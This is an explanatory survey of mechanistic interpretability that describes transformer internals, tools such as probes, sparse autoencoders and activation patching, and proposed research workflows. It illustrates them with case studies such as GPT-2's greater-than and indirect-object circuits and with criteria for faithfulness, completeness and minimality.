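# Structured workflows for mechanistic interpretability: stating what an explanation must do, locating concepts and verifying their causal role

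## What there is to explain inside a neural network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers examine and alter a neural network's internal parts to learn how it computes its outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, through many small corrections that improve the network's output on example data. Developers write the training procedure, but they do not write the method the trained network uses to reach an answer, and mostly do not know what it is. Researchers try to recover that method, and several groups have proposed doing so in a fixed order: decide what the explanation has to achieve, find the parts that may matter, test those parts by changing them, and describe the result in words that other people can use.

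A language model will probably continue the text "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and the text "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". We want to know where and how the model's computations for these two texts diverge.

### From text to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for people who want to try interpretability experiments without programming. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises these vectors. Write $h_\ell$ for the vectors at all token positions after layer $\ell$. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),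 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the revision in two steps, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Each layer adds something to the vectors it receives and passes the sum along, so the vectors after the last layer equal the starting vectors plus everything the layers added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each part of the network contributed to it.

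The term $\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, which consists of several attention heads in parallel. For each token position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. Only heads move information between positions, so the word "France" can influence the prediction after "is" only if some head carries information about it there.

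The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector $h$ by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix: $\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The entries of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the neurons. Each neuron is thus one number per position, and it adds a fixed column of $W_2$, scaled by that number, to the residual stream.

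After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. *Interchange Intervention*, a Stanford tutorial (Arora and Wu, 2023), reports these probabilities for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. After "The capital of Italy is", "Rome" gets about 16 per cent, ahead of "the" at 7 and "Milan" at 5. After "The capital of Spain is", "Madrid" gets about 11 per cent, with "the" close behind. Even in an easy case like this, an explanation has to account for a shift in a probability distribution.

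*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) traced how the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, gets from a country to its capital. It used 225 prompts that combined 15 sentence templates with 15 countries. Two heads late in the network copy the country's name to the final position, and a later MLP adds a vector that moves the residual stream towards the name of the capital. One of the two heads also maps some countries to their capitals by itself.

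### Components, concepts, features and circuits

A component is any part of a network that researchers can study separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. An activation is the set of numbers a component produces while the network processes one input. Activations change from input to input, even though the network's weights stay the same.

A concept is a property that people can name and that the network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this sentence is about Italy". Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a name for it. Networks may well contain many unnamed units, but most research deals with concepts that people readily understand.

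A feature is a direction or region in activation space that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. If "Italy" corresponds to a direction $\phi$, then $\phi^\top h$ measures roughly how strongly "Italy" is present in the activation $h$. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than is common, requiring a feature both to predict the concept and to have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. But they warn that many of the features current methods extract may have no causal role.

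A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that someone proposes as the part that performs a task. The two heads and the late MLP in GPT-2, with the connections between them, form a small circuit.

Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The most famous example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so they cannot all have their own axis. For example, if three arrows in a plane represent three features and are 120 degrees apart, at least two of them have a component along each axis, however they are rotated. Measuring along one arrow therefore also picks up some of the others, which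 does little harm as long as few features are active at once. Researchers disagree about whether this explanation fits large language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as the learned features that were supposed to improve on them.

### Four tools

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a concept from activations. To look for "Italy", they would collect the activations $h$ at the word "is" from many prompts, some about Italy and some about other countries, and fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ is near 1 for the Italian prompts and near 0 for the rest. High accuracy on new prompts means that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

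A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large set, which it learns without needing a list of concepts in advance. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$. In the standard version, training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second grows with the total strength of the features in use, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and guesses a label for it, such as "Italy".

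Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average or another uninformative value. If "Paris" is no longer the top prediction after a head is zeroed, the head mattered, but it is hard to tell what it contributed. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), activations carry many pieces of information at once (that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a place, which place it is), and ablation disturbs the output if any of them matters. They mildly prefer the average to zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation.

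Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component produces on another input. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and save its activations. Run it again on "The capital of France is", but overwrite the activation of one component at one position with the saved value, and let the rest of the computation go ahead. Does "Paris" become "Rome"? Then put everything back and try the next component. If $x$ is the French prompt, $x'$ the Italian one, $S$ the component and $M$ the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the effect of the patch is

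$$s_S = M(x) - M(x_{S \leftarrow h_S(x')})$$

and a large positive value means that the patch pushed the output from "Paris" towards "Rome".

Some patching results can be predicted from the architecture without running an experiment. Both prompts begin with "The capital of", and no position receives information from later ones, so the activations on those three words are identical and swapping them changes nothing. Replacing the residual stream at the country's name before the first layer is equivalent to retyping the prompt, provided each name is a single token. Replacing it at "is" after the last layer is equivalent to pasting in the answer. Both of these patches produce the Italian prediction, but neither shows how the model computes it. The informative patches lie in between, where the country's identity moves from one position to another. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own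 Computations* (2025) reports a pattern of this kind for prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". Most patches between them leave the answer unchanged, but patches at certain combinations of layer and token change it every time.

A single successful patch supports only a narrow conclusion. Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", took the layer-20 activation at the end of the landmark's name, and put it in the matching place in the run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so that activation was sufficient to switch the answer in that context. The patch does not establish that the information is only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of landmarks. Testing these possibilities requires patching across layers, positions and prompts.

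Even a sweep over every component misses those whose activations are the same on both prompts. Patching such a component changes nothing, so $s_S$ is exactly zero however much the network depends on it. The French and Italian prompts are both in English, and both call for the capital of a country. The experiment would therefore miss a head that carried "the answer is a capital city", even if that head were indispensable. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", where patching finds components that distinguish the two politicians but none that deal with political leaders in general. Finding the missed components requires a pair of prompts on which their activations differ. Contrasting "The capital of Italy is" with "The currency of Italy is" varies the question while keeping the country fixed, and contrasting it with its Italian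 translation varies the language.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine a model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. Patching does both, but a probe on its own can't support causal claims because it doesn't intervene.

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four meanings of "mechanistic". The narrow technical meaning requires causal mechanisms at the level of a network's intermediate representations, and the broad technical meaning covers any study of a model's internals. The other two meanings are cultural. One refers to the work of a particular community that grew up around AI safety, and the other to all interpretability research. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input,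 such as the pixels of an image, that most affect the output. Some authors now want to reserve the term for a complete causal path from input to output.

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define mechanistic work differently, as the study of the mechanisms behind generalisation. It investigates how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it made one particular decision. In the capital cities example, a single patch that turns "Paris" into "Rome" intervenes on the model's internals and so meets Barez and colleagues' criterion. But it contributes little to the explanation Sharkey and colleagues want until we find that the same components play the same role for Spain and Egypt. The end-to-end standard would also require an account of how the network recognises that the sentence is about capitals.

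### Four stages

Stating desiderata means setting the requirements for an explanation or component before searching for it. Localisation means identifying the components or directions that may carry a concept or perform a task. Causal verification means changing one of these candidates and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Translation means stating the finding in words that its intended users can understand and check.

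These are separated because a plausible account of a network's internals can be false, and Barez and colleagues criticize the field for often accepting plausibility in place of rigorous testing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first derive Texas and then its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Both would produce the same output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) located a group of features for Texas, suppressed them, and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", as expected if Texas is an intermediate step. They also found evidence that the direct association works alongside the two-step route, so either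 explanation alone would be incomplete.

Labels can mislead in the same way. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An existing automated description of the neuron, based on the texts that activate it, does not mention John.

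## The workflows that have been proposed

A workflow is an ordered set of stages, each with an input, an output and a condition for going back. For example, a stage for describing neurons takes a neuron and the texts that activate it, and produces a short description. The description of the Llama neuron that promotes "John" did not mention John. In a workflow, a researcher who finds a mismatch like that goes back to write a better description, or returns to an earlier stage to ask whether the neuron is a sensible unit to describe.

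Many published workflows summarise what researchers were already doing. By 2023 several groups had worked out how small language models perform particular tasks, and other authors then wrote down the steps those projects shared. A project on how GPT-2 compares years shows these steps clearly.

### The greater-than study

GPT-2 small is poor at mathematics in general, but it continues the sentence "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how it does this. The model was small enough for them to test every attention head and every MLP.

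Hanna and colleagues built 10,000 sentences from one template, with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". GPT-2 splits "1732" into the tokens "17" and "32", but "1700" is a single token, so "00" never follows "17" in ordinary text. They therefore left out every year that forms a single token. They also left out the lowest and highest remaining start years of each century, so that every sentence had at least one right and one wrong answer.

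Their main metric was the probability of all valid end years minus the probability of all invalid ones. If $Y$ stands for the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ for the probability of the two-digit continuation $y$, this is

$$\sum_{y>Y} p_y - \sum_{y\le Y} p_y$$

which runs from −1 to 1. GPT-2 averaged 81.7 per cent, and its top prediction was valid every time. But a model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score without reading the start year. As a check, they also measured $p_{Y+1} - p_{Y-1}$, the jump in probability from the year just before the start year to the year just after it. For the "99" model this is almost always zero. For GPT-2 it averaged 6 per cent.

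Finding the responsible parts required a second set of inputs to patch from. These were the same sentences with the last two digits of each start year changed to 01. A component that favours years after 32 on the original sentence will favour years after 01 on the altered one, and these include nearly all the wrong answers to the original.

They used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes what a component sends along one route instead of what it sends to everything after it. For example, they could alter MLP 10's direct contribution to the logits while layer 11 still received MLP 10's normal output.

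GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, in layers numbered 0 to 11. Hanna and colleagues patched each one's direct path to the logits, using a smaller set of 490 sentences, and identified the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and one head in layer 9. The MLPs need heads to bring them the start year from earlier in the sentence, so the team then worked backwards, looking for components that affect the output through MLP 11, then through MLP 10, and so on. This added six heads in layers 5 to 8.

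They then tested the whole circuit by sending the original sentences along its connections and the 01 sentences through the rest of the network. The metric came to 72.7 per cent, about nine tenths of the full model's score. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model now gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. A later extension traced the circuit back to the input through the first four MLPs and three heads in layer 0, with almost no further loss.

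To find out what each component does, the researchers multiplied its output by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits, a technique called the logit lens. This gives a list of the tokens the component promotes. The attention heads attend to the start year and promote that same year at the end of the sentence, so they seem to carry the year there. MLPs 9 and 10 promote the years after it. MLP 11 mostly promotes the next 50 years or so, a plausible range for wars and pilgrimages. MLP 8 showed no such pattern. Patching its direct route to the logits lowered performance by only 14 per cent, while patching its routes through the later MLPs lowered it by 39 per cent, so it mostly prepares information for them.

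Within MLP 10, most of the 3,072 neurons made almost no difference. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because each one can only scale a fixed output vector, while the cutoff between right and wrong answers moves with the start year. The ten most important neurons added together approximate that cutoff, and the top 100 or 200 produce a much sharper one.

Finally, Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on other prompts. It worked well on "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" (98.8 per cent recovery) and on price ranges (88.9 per cent), but recovered only 67.8 per cent on a rising list of years, "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17". They searched again and found that this task also uses MLP 7 and two more heads. Including these raised recovery to 90.3 per cent.

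### From one study to a general procedure

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, took the greater-than study as their worked example of a workflow they saw in several projects. It has three steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, build a dataset that reproduces it, and choose a metric for how far the model shows it.
2. Choose a level of detail, such as heads and MLPs, single neurons, or separate copies of each component for each token position. This turns the network into a graph of connected units.
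3. Patch again and again, removing as many unnecessary units and connections as possible.

Researchers repeat these steps with a slightly different dataset or level of detail "until they are satisfied with the explanation of the circuit components". Conmy and colleagues automated only the third step, which comes before working out what each component does. Their algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of GPT-2's 32,000 connections for the greater-than task, and earlier manual work had also found all 68.

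"Until they are satisfied" is a loose stopping rule that can leave the mechanism unclear, as it did in the greater-than study. The circuit recovers nine tenths of the behaviour, but it might do so by comparing numbers or by using a lookup table, in which the heads deliver "32" and the MLPs promote a memorised list of larger numbers. Hanna and colleagues could not tell which, and guessed that the truth is somewhere in between.

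The first step also limits which tasks the workflow can be used on. Hanna and colleagues recommend tasks that the model can already perform and that have clearly right and wrong single-token answers. Each input also needs a partner that differs by a word or two and has a different answer, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". "Paris is in" would be a poor choice, because many continuations are reasonable. These requirements are sensible, but few of the questions people have about language models meet them. Sharkey and colleagues call the result "streetlight interpretability", since the published successes come from tasks that researchers picked because they were easy to study, and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well.

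Later versions split the same work into more steps. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives five for a circuit study: choosing a behaviour and dataset, defining the graph, localising, interpreting and evaluating. The interpretation step now has its own condition for revising a hypothesis. For example, a researcher might notice that a head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, and hypothesise that its function is to stop the model from copying. Disabling the head should then remove the effect. If it doesn't, the researcher needs a new hypothesis.

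The circuit pipeline in Sharkey and colleagues also has five steps: define the task, decompose the network, find the relevant parts, repeatedly describe those parts and test the descriptions, and validate the finished circuit. The last step checks whether the circuit reproduces what the full network does and whether it has too many or too few parts. Sharkey and colleagues add that papers rarely show the repeated describing and testing, because authors present only their final description. Readers therefore usually can't tell whether an explanation passed its test on the first attempt, which would be more convincing, or was the only one of twenty to pass.

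### Starting from parts or from concepts

The proposals differ most in what the researcher starts with. In component-first work, researchers divide the network into parts and ask what each part does. In concept-first work, they name a concept and look for the parts that represent it. Sharkey and colleagues call these approaches reverse engineering and concept-based interpretability.

Their workflow for reverse engineering is a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, and test whether the hypotheses predict the network's behaviour. If a test fails, either the description or the choice of parts was wrong. The main difference from Conmy and colleagues is that the choice of parts is itself a hypothesis to test, rather than a matter of how much detail the researcher wants. Training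 may have produced mechanisms that don't line up with architectural units such as heads and neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review from July 2026, still gives the cycle as the usual procedure.

Rai and colleagues make a similar distinction between targeted and open-ended studies of features. A targeted study starts from a concept, for example "this text is Python code". The researcher hypothesises that a certain activation or neuron encodes the concept, then verifies this, often with a probe. An open-ended study starts from an activation and aims to list everything it encodes. Its first stage, observing, produces raw material such as the texts that most activate a neuron, and its second, explaining, produces a label. In one project, people were told to mark a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category covered at least 80 per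 cent of its strongest activations.

A targeted study can therefore reach its last stage without any intervention on the network. "Verification" here means only confirming that the information is present. Rai and colleagues mention that some researchers then alter the feature and watch the output, but the two-stage workflow doesn't require this.

In the greater-than study, for example, a concept-first approach that ended with a plot would have reported a mechanism that the interventions do not support. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the activations entering the MLPs in two dimensions, the start years lay in order, increasing clockwise, which looked like the structure a model would need to compare numbers. But removing those dimensions changed performance very little. Even after they erased all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the metric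 fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

Concept-first work also can't find what nobody has thought of. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would add the digits and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only afterwards. Someone probing for carried digits could have got a negative result or, worse, a weak positive one, and neither would have pointed to the method the network used.

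Component-first work avoids this problem but depends on having the right parts. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model's general training text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while others trained on chat-formatted text had one. A researcher who had only the first kind could label every feature correctly and never come across refusal. The method of observation also affects what a researcher can find. One example is the prompt "English translation for nourriture is", which a model should complete with "food". Rai and colleagues point out that the logit lens is unlikely to reveal that the model has recognised French, because that information helps the model choose the answer but isn't part of it.

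Sharkey and colleagues report that the texts which most activate an arbitrary direction often suggest a plausible description, even if the direction does not correspond to a real unit of the model. In one experiment on BERT, an older language model from Google, annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which dataset the texts came from. So even when a workflow starts from parts, human concepts can enter at the description stage, where a researcher may not notice them.

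Circuit studies combine the two approaches. Researchers choose a task using their own concepts, then search for the parts of the model that perform it without assuming what those parts do. The circuit tends to be named after the task, which can be misleading. Hanna and colleagues studied a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2. Given "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should predict an earlier year, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a later one. They also found the circuit at work on lists of years in random order, which require no comparison. On the prompt "17YY is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model uses different heads and MLPs and just repeats YY. "Greater-than" is therefore a good name for the task, but perhaps not for what the circuit responds to, which might be better described as something like "a later year usually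 comes next".

Researchers now test the two kinds of search separately. The 2025 competition at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, had one track for finding circuits and another for finding where activations hold a given variable. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report clear gains in both tracks, but only three teams entered the circuit track, with eight methods, and only one team entered the variable track, with two.

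### Workflows that end in use

The workflows described so far end in an explanation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, criticise earlier surveys for stopping there and propose a workflow that ends in a better model. The first step, locating, diagnoses a behaviour by finding the components responsible for it. Steering usually means adding a chosen direction to activations to change behaviour, but Zhang and colleagues use the term for any manipulation of the located components that alters the output. The last step, improving, applies locating and steering to make the model better aligned, more capable or more efficient.

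The survey's most useful advice is on the order of work within the locating stage. Intervening on components one at a time gives the best evidence, but each intervention needs its own run of the model, so the compute required grows with the number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend starting with methods that need less compute, such as looking for large activations. In a project on changing the style of a text, researchers compared each neuron's average activation on two styles of writing and chose the neurons that were much more active on the original style as candidates for switching off. A large activation proves little by itself, since a later layer may cancel it, so this method only shortens the list of candidates.

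Sharkey and colleagues count practical success as one form of validation of an explanation, and as a stronger one if the method beats alternatives that don't use the explanation. But a model can improve for reasons other than the ones its developers had in mind. For example, switching off a group of "style neurons" may change the style of a model's output even if half of them have nothing to do with style. This is a problem for someone who wants to know how the model represents style, though it hardly matters to a developer who only wants to change it.

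*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a workflow that also ends with practical use, but puts causal tests in the middle. Its five stages are probe design, feature extraction, causal validation, robustness testing and deployment. Probe design includes writing down what would count as success or failure before collecting any data. Features extracted in the second stage remain candidates until an intervention in the third changes behaviour in the predicted direction. In deployment, the features serve as monitors whose error rates the operator has measured.

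Munigety tried this on GPT-2 small, with sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Munigety did not run the stages in order. Activation patching, which belongs to the third stage, came before feature extraction because its results showed where in the network to train the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder then produced features that responded very selectively to particular names. The model was still correct on 98 per cent of the prompts after fifteen of these features were ablated together, so without the causal stage it would have been easy to overstate their importance.

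Another workflow divides a project into four stages by how much the researcher knows. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. In exploration, they have no hypothesis yet and run many quick experiments to learn as much as possible per hour. Understanding starts once they can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count against it. In distillation, they reduce the findings to a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Newcomers often get stuck in exploration because they think they should already be in the understanding stage. The other workflows include little guidance on exploration, since most of them begin with a behaviour or concept already chosen.

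| Workflow | Starting point | Stages | Stopping rule | Does it loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conmy and colleagues | A behaviour | Behaviour, dataset and metric; level of detail; patching | Researchers are satisfied with the explanation | Yes, with a new dataset or level of detail |
| Rai and colleagues, circuit study | A behaviour | Behaviour and dataset; graph; localisation; interpretation; evaluation | The circuit passes evaluation | Yes, to a new hypothesis about a component |
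| Rai and colleagues, targeted study | A concept | Hypothesis; verification | A probe or similar check gives an answer | Only to ask the same of other activations |
| Rai and colleagues, open-ended study | An activation | Observe; explain | The features have labels | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues, cycle | A network | Decomposition; description; validation | The description predicts behaviour | Yes, to either earlier stage |
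| Sharkey and colleagues, circuit pipeline | A task | Task; decomposition; relevant parts; description and testing; final validation | The circuit passes final validation | Yes, within the fourth stage |
| Zhang and colleagues | A behaviour to improve | Locate; steer; improve | The model improves | No |
| Munigety | A hypothesis | Probe design; feature extraction; causal validation; robustness testing; deployment | The monitor has known error rates | Yes, in practice |
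| Division by state of knowledge | A problem | Ideation; exploration; understanding; distillation | The evidence would persuade a sceptic | Yes, to understanding or exploration |

### Making the return conditions explicit

Most of the decisions in the last two columns rest on someone's judgement, even when software fixes the order of the steps. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source framework that runs a study as a pipeline, with the steps in the order supplied, which makes the study easier to reproduce. The researcher still has to decide whether the result calls for another round.

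An AI agent that carries out the whole loop needs a rule for that decision as well. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent, HyVE, which explains an already located circuit one component at a time. The agent examines the component's activations and attention patterns and proposes a role for it. It then plans an intervention and writes down which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it before running the intervention. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, with the refuted one as added context. Khan and colleagues withheld the list of standard role labels until HyVE had finished with every component, so that ready-made concepts would not narrow its hypotheses.

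They tested HyVE on 84 small transformers whose circuits implement known programs, so its explanations could be checked against the right answers. With the best language model for each measure, the agent chose the right label for 79 per cent of components and described the overall task correctly for 83 per cent of circuits. Its written descriptions of single components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

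The stronger models usually had reasonable hypotheses, and most failures came in testing them. Some plans did not test the whole claim, some code crashed, and some hypotheses remained unresolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 per cent of its code ran without error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models write code more reliably, so crashes are probably less common now. An incomplete test is harder to notice than a crash because it runs without error and can still return "supported".

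Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from an ordinary language model, the part of Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. But other researchers had already published an analysis of that circuit, and an agent may remember a published answer instead of working it out. The main test used artificial circuits for this reason.

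## Desiderata: stating what an explanation must achieve

Researchers set desiderata in advance, much as HyVE specifies what would refute a hypothesis before testing it. But authors use the word in several senses. Some mean the purpose of an explanation, such as helping a doctor decide whether to rely on a diagnosis. Others mean standards that any good explanation should meet, such as reproducing the model's behaviour. Others mean causal properties of the component they are looking for, such as that swapping its activation should change which country the model is talking about without changing the language. An explanation can do well on one of these and badly on another, so it helps to distinguish them.

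### Purposes and audiences

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that the demand for interpretability comes from the gap between what a model's test score measures and what matters once the model is in use. Lipton lists five purposes from the literature: trust, finding causes in the world, coping with new conditions, informing human decisions, and checking that decisions are fair. These purposes need more precise definitions. For example, if "trust" only means confidence that the model performs well, a good enough test score provides it and the explanation adds nothing.

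One of Lipton's examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma. This was correct on the historical data because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed aggressive treatment, asthma patients would get less of it and the prediction would stop being true. An explanation for this purpose has to reveal that the model associates asthma with lower risk, but it doesn't have to identify the neurons involved.

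In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argue that people need explanations when they have not fully specified the problem. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so engineers want to examine its reasoning as well as its test results. Sorting letters by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm and the problem is well understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest that the right explanation depends on how much time the user has (a doctor at a bedside may have a minute, a scientist hours), how much expertise they have, and whether they want to understand one decision or a general pattern.

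Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three ways to test whether an explanation achieves its purpose. Experts can use it in their real work, or lay people can use it in a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output. Researchers can also score it with a formal measure, such as its number of parts, without involving people. This third way costs the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated the measure. Most evaluations of circuits use formal measures, usually without such validation.

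The intended audience may not want an explanation of the model's mechanism. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, used a language model to classify about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing systems, and found that researchers outside that field rarely use explanations of internal components. A regulator, for instance, might only need to know that a model works equally well for two groups of people.

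How precise a mechanistic explanation must be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation is often enough for steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conclude that researchers can only interpret a network at a chosen level of precision, and that choosing how to measure precision is a value judgement.

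### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The best-known standards for circuits come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). In its task, which Munigety later borrowed, GPT-2 small is given a text that mentions Mary and John and then describes John giving something away. The model should continue with "Mary". The circuit for this task has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

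When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which normally do little of this work, had taken over. A circuit without these backup heads could perform the task well and still be an incomplete account of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria.

Let $M$ be the whole model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over examples. $F(C)$ was computed by replacing the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. The full model scored $F(M) = 3.56$.

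Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The difference was 0.46, which means that the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's score.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when the same parts are missing from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which can do the task alone. A researcher who finds only the first has a perfectly faithful explanation. But if we take $K$ to be that whole circuit, nothing remains of the explanation, while the model still succeeds by using the second one.

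A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. They tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, and the differences were small. Then they searched for bad cases, adding heads to $K$ one by one to make the difference as large as possible. The largest they found was 3.09, nearly the model's entire score. The sets that produced such large differences usually mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not say what these sets had in common.

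Minimality requires every head to matter in at least some circumstances. For each head $v$ in the circuit there should be a set $K$ of other heads in it for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy. In the model with two identical circuits, removing one part of the first changes nothing as long as the second still works, but it matters a lot once the second is gone. Every head in Wang and colleagues' circuit passed, though for some of them the effect was only about 1 per cent of the model's score.

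These standards can conflict. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. The simpler circuit was more faithful. Its score differed from the model's by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, possibly because it left out heads that lower the score. But it was clearly less complete, because when the name movers were removed, the model still had its backups and the simpler circuit had nothing to replace them. Someone who required only faithfulness would have chosen the simpler circuit and never learned about the backups. The fuller circuit's advantage is limited, though, since the search for bad cases found similarly large differences for both circuits.

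Later work often uses normalised versions. Arora and colleagues write $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated and, in the notation above, compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{F(M \setminus C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without it. Completeness defined this way takes little compute, but it checks only one of the 67 million cases, the one where $K$ is the whole circuit. That check can miss backup heads left out of the circuit. If they depend on heads in the circuit for information about which name to copy, ablating the circuit disables them too, and the score is still near 0. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes the original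 criterion as the closest available proxy for whether a circuit runs the same algorithm as the model, but impractical to compute.

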